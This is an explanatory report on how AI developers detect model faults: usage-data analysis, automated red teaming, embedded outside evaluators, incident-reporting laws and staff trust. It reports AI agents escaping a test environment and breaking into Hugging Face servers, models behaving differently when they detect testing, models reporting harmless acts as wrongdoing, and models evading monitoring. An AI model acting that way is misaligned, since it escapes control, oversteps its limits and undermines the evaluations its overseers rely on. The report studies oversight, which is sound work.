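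AI developers face the same incentives when they report to a government about their own models. Anthropic says it notified the government several times before the release and that nobody objected. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the export controls could discourage companies from being open with officials in future. So far the opposite has happened. Anthropic has promised to share more, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 that summer while discussing the release with the government daily. But both companies had just seen that officials could take a model off the market, so their openness is poor evidence that they trusted the government to use the information fairly.

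## Sources of safety information that need no goodwill from users

A developer may be able to find faults in its models without anyone volunteering a report. It already has its users' conversations, and it can use one model to attack another or let outside evaluators work inside the company. If the developer found every fault in these ways before users did, losing their trust would not harm safety, even if they all stopped reporting. This is a more serious objection to the claim that lost trust harms safety than the cases in which angry users kept reporting.

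### Analysing usage data

Anthropic's Clio system, described in a 2024 paper by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, looks for patterns in conversations with Claude. Claude first summarises each conversation in a large sample, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters, and Claude writes a title and description for each cluster. Clio drops any cluster that comes from too few people. Staff can then see what people use the model for without reading their conversations.

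The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In real conversations, it found a network of accounts that used Claude to write spam for manipulating search results. No single conversation broke the rules, so a filter that checked them one at a time would have missed the network, and the spammers were unlikely to report themselves. Clio also showed that Anthropic's filters had sometimes wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their CVs.

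Usage data is probably most valuable for detecting harms that users would never report. For example, OpenAI used it to estimate heavy emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

But a log often doesn't show that anything went wrong. If someone asks about a drug dose and gets a confident wrong answer, the conversation looks like thousands of others in which the answer was right. Dai and colleagues make a similar point when they say of Clio that a collection of all chats is quite different from reports that people submit because they noticed a problem. Rare faults are also easy to miss. In a sample of a million conversations, a fault that affects one in 200,000 would appear about five times, and a rule that excludes small clusters could remove it. Anthropic could relax the rule, but that would weaken privacy somewhat.

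Users can also withhold this information. Someone who doesn't want a company searching their chats can discuss sensitive subjects with a model on their own computer instead, and the developer then can't see the conversations in which a bad answer could do the most harm.

### Automated red teaming

In automated red teaming, developers use one model to look for failures in another. Ethan Perez and colleagues published an early example in 2022. They used a language model to write test questions for a large chatbot and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies, and found tens of thousands.

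Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests longer exchanges. A person writes a short description of a situation, one model plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model can use, and another model scores the result. Anthropic tried 111 of these situations on 14 models. Among other results, some models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company putting sugar in candy. Ordinary users would probably not have discovered this.

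Developers can run such tests before release and repeat them on every new version, so they are well suited to checking whether an old fault has returned. But to catch a new kind of fault, someone usually has to think of the right situation to test, and the scoring model has to recognise the failure. The experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests that the scoring model sometimes fails to do so, and Anthropic's internal tests missed most of the Claude Code faults of spring 2026.

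Short tests may miss faults that develop slowly. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists among the limits of late testing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

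Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or undermine their developers, argues that outsiders need to see models during development, not just shortly before release. Its main example is an incident OpenAI revealed in July 2026, in which a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The problem arose too early for tests of a finished model to catch it, and OpenAI's customers could not have warned the company about its own experiments.

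Outside evaluators used to have little independence. Under the contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), they needed the company's written approval before publishing anything. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), the companies still wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they worried about trade secrets.

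Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving this access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own terms. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the other.

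| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with employee-like access, including internal tools | Six people for four months, on agreed subjects | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
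| Publication | No company veto; METR can disclose whether its findings depend on redacted material | Two reports; statements by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or separate evidence | One report, on released models only; a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full findings |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Critics made the same point about the whole OpenAI programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators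 but judged the terms to fall short of what Sam Altman had promised.

Giving outside assessors more access does not guarantee that the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

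Evaluators also need to be independent of the company, which is hard to arrange while nobody has settled who should pay them. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators with a large business to protect may be slower to publish embarrassing findings.

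Even with perfect access, a team of six cannot see most of what happens to customers after release. They are more likely to find a gap in a company's monitoring than to find that its chatbot gives bad advice about a rare disease.

### Legal duties to report incidents

Governments can require developers to report serious incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act does this for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. A general chatbot is not usually high-risk, but Article 55 of the Act covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

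| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly to the EU's AI Office | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Serious incidents of similar kinds | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
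| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Start date | Originally 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |

Article 73 has little practical effect for now because the EU has moved to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for most such systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duties under Article 55 and SB 53 already apply.

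SB 53 covers only serious incidents. Its clause on loss of control would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because the break-in caused no known injuries. The clause on deception might, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most faults that users report to developers fall far short of these thresholds.

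A company can also report only the incidents it knows about. Under SB 53, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and under Article 73 they begin when the provider, or in some cases the business using the system, becomes aware of it. If users have stopped telling a company about harmful answers, the reporting period may never begin. The duty could even discourage a company from looking too hard for incidents, although ignoring complaints would also carry legal risks.

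*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators. SB 53 later enacted the first two but no safe harbour, so an independent tester in California still depends on each developer's promises. Under the law, the Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of critical incidents from the public as well as companies.

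### Reports to someone other than the developer

Dai and colleagues want to extend outside reporting to much more ordinary faults. They propose aggregated individual reporting, in which anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience with it. The developer, a business customer such as a hospital, or an independent body could run the scheme, and would combine the reports over time and act when it saw a pattern.

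Their model is the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. One case of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves very little, but an unusual number of cases gives health agencies a reason to investigate. Bug bounties, by contrast, mostly require each report to prove a fault on its own.

Suppose software that writes up doctors' appointments tends to make mistakes when a patient has to take medicines on a schedule, and ten hospitals each receive three complaints about this in a month. Each hospital might dismiss its complaints as isolated slips, but a body that received all 30 would probably notice what they had in common.

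An outside body would still need usage data from the developer. Thirty complaints would be alarming if the software had written 1,000 notes, but much less so if it had written a million. Dai and colleagues ran into this problem with public posts about ChatGPT. The number of posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support seemed to grow substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and an outsider could have noticed this almost as it happened. But nobody could tell how common such use was without OpenAI's usage data.

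The scheme also depends on volunteers, though they don't have to trust the developer, just as pilots who report to NASA don't have to trust the FAA. A neutral recipient would help less if it couldn't influence fixes. In the earlier model, a user who had lost trust put the chance that a report would lead to action at 0.2. If an outside body removed the risk of punishment but offered no reward, a report to it would be worth 0.2 × 30 − 8 = −2, and the user would still prefer to post publicly. If the body could raise that chance to 0.5, the report would be worth 7, and the user would send it.

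No public scheme of this kind is in mainstream use for AI, so there are no results to compare with those of bug bounties. A scheme would also have to handle organised campaigns. Thousands of #keep4o supporters could have filed reports about GPT-5 in a week, and reviewers would have had to separate evidence of harm from a wish for the old model's return.

### Trust inside the companies

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and employees may keep quiet if they think they could lose their jobs for speaking openly. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised this concern. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both sides.

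OpenAI said on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

The researchers disagreed. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody explained what he had done wrong. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

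The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. The dismissals may affect other staff in the same way whoever is right. The three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Colleagues who don't know which disclosure broke the rules may decide it is safest to say very little to any evaluator.

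OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research could add to this caution. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This helps OpenAI protect its secrets, but it also prevents such an employee from complaining to the evaluators about management in confidence. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

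California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who disclose a serious danger, but only if they disclose it to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. The listed recipients do not include outside evaluators such as METR.

METR could help establish whether the dismissals made people more cautious by comparing how many employees of OpenAI and of Anthropic approached it with a concern before and after 9 October. If the number fell only at OpenAI, the dismissals would be a likely cause, although the company's new rules on contact could have a similar effect.

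### Which source is likely to catch a fault first

Nobody has compared these sources on the same set of faults, so the table is a judgement based on how each one works and its findings so far.

| Fault | Likely first source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many accounts using a model for the same scam | Usage-data analysis | The pattern is visible only across accounts |
| A new model that falls for an old jailbreak | Automated red teaming | The developer can test for it before release |
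| A model that evades monitoring during training | Staff or embedded evaluators | Customers never see the model at this stage |
| A coding agent that misreads a project and deletes the wrong files | Power users | They know what the agent should have done |
| Small errors that affect one group across several products | Aggregated reports, if a suitable body existed | No single company would receive enough complaints |
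| A chatbot that slowly encourages a delusion | Usage-data analysis, or the user's relatives | The user may be grateful to the chatbot |

The table excludes mandatory reports because a company has to know about an incident before it can report it. Regulators can still learn from these reports about dangers that other developers share.

These sources also work better when combined with user reports. Once a user reports a strange failure, a developer can search its logs for similar cases and write an automated test to catch the fault if it returns. Without that first report, the developer may not know what to search for.
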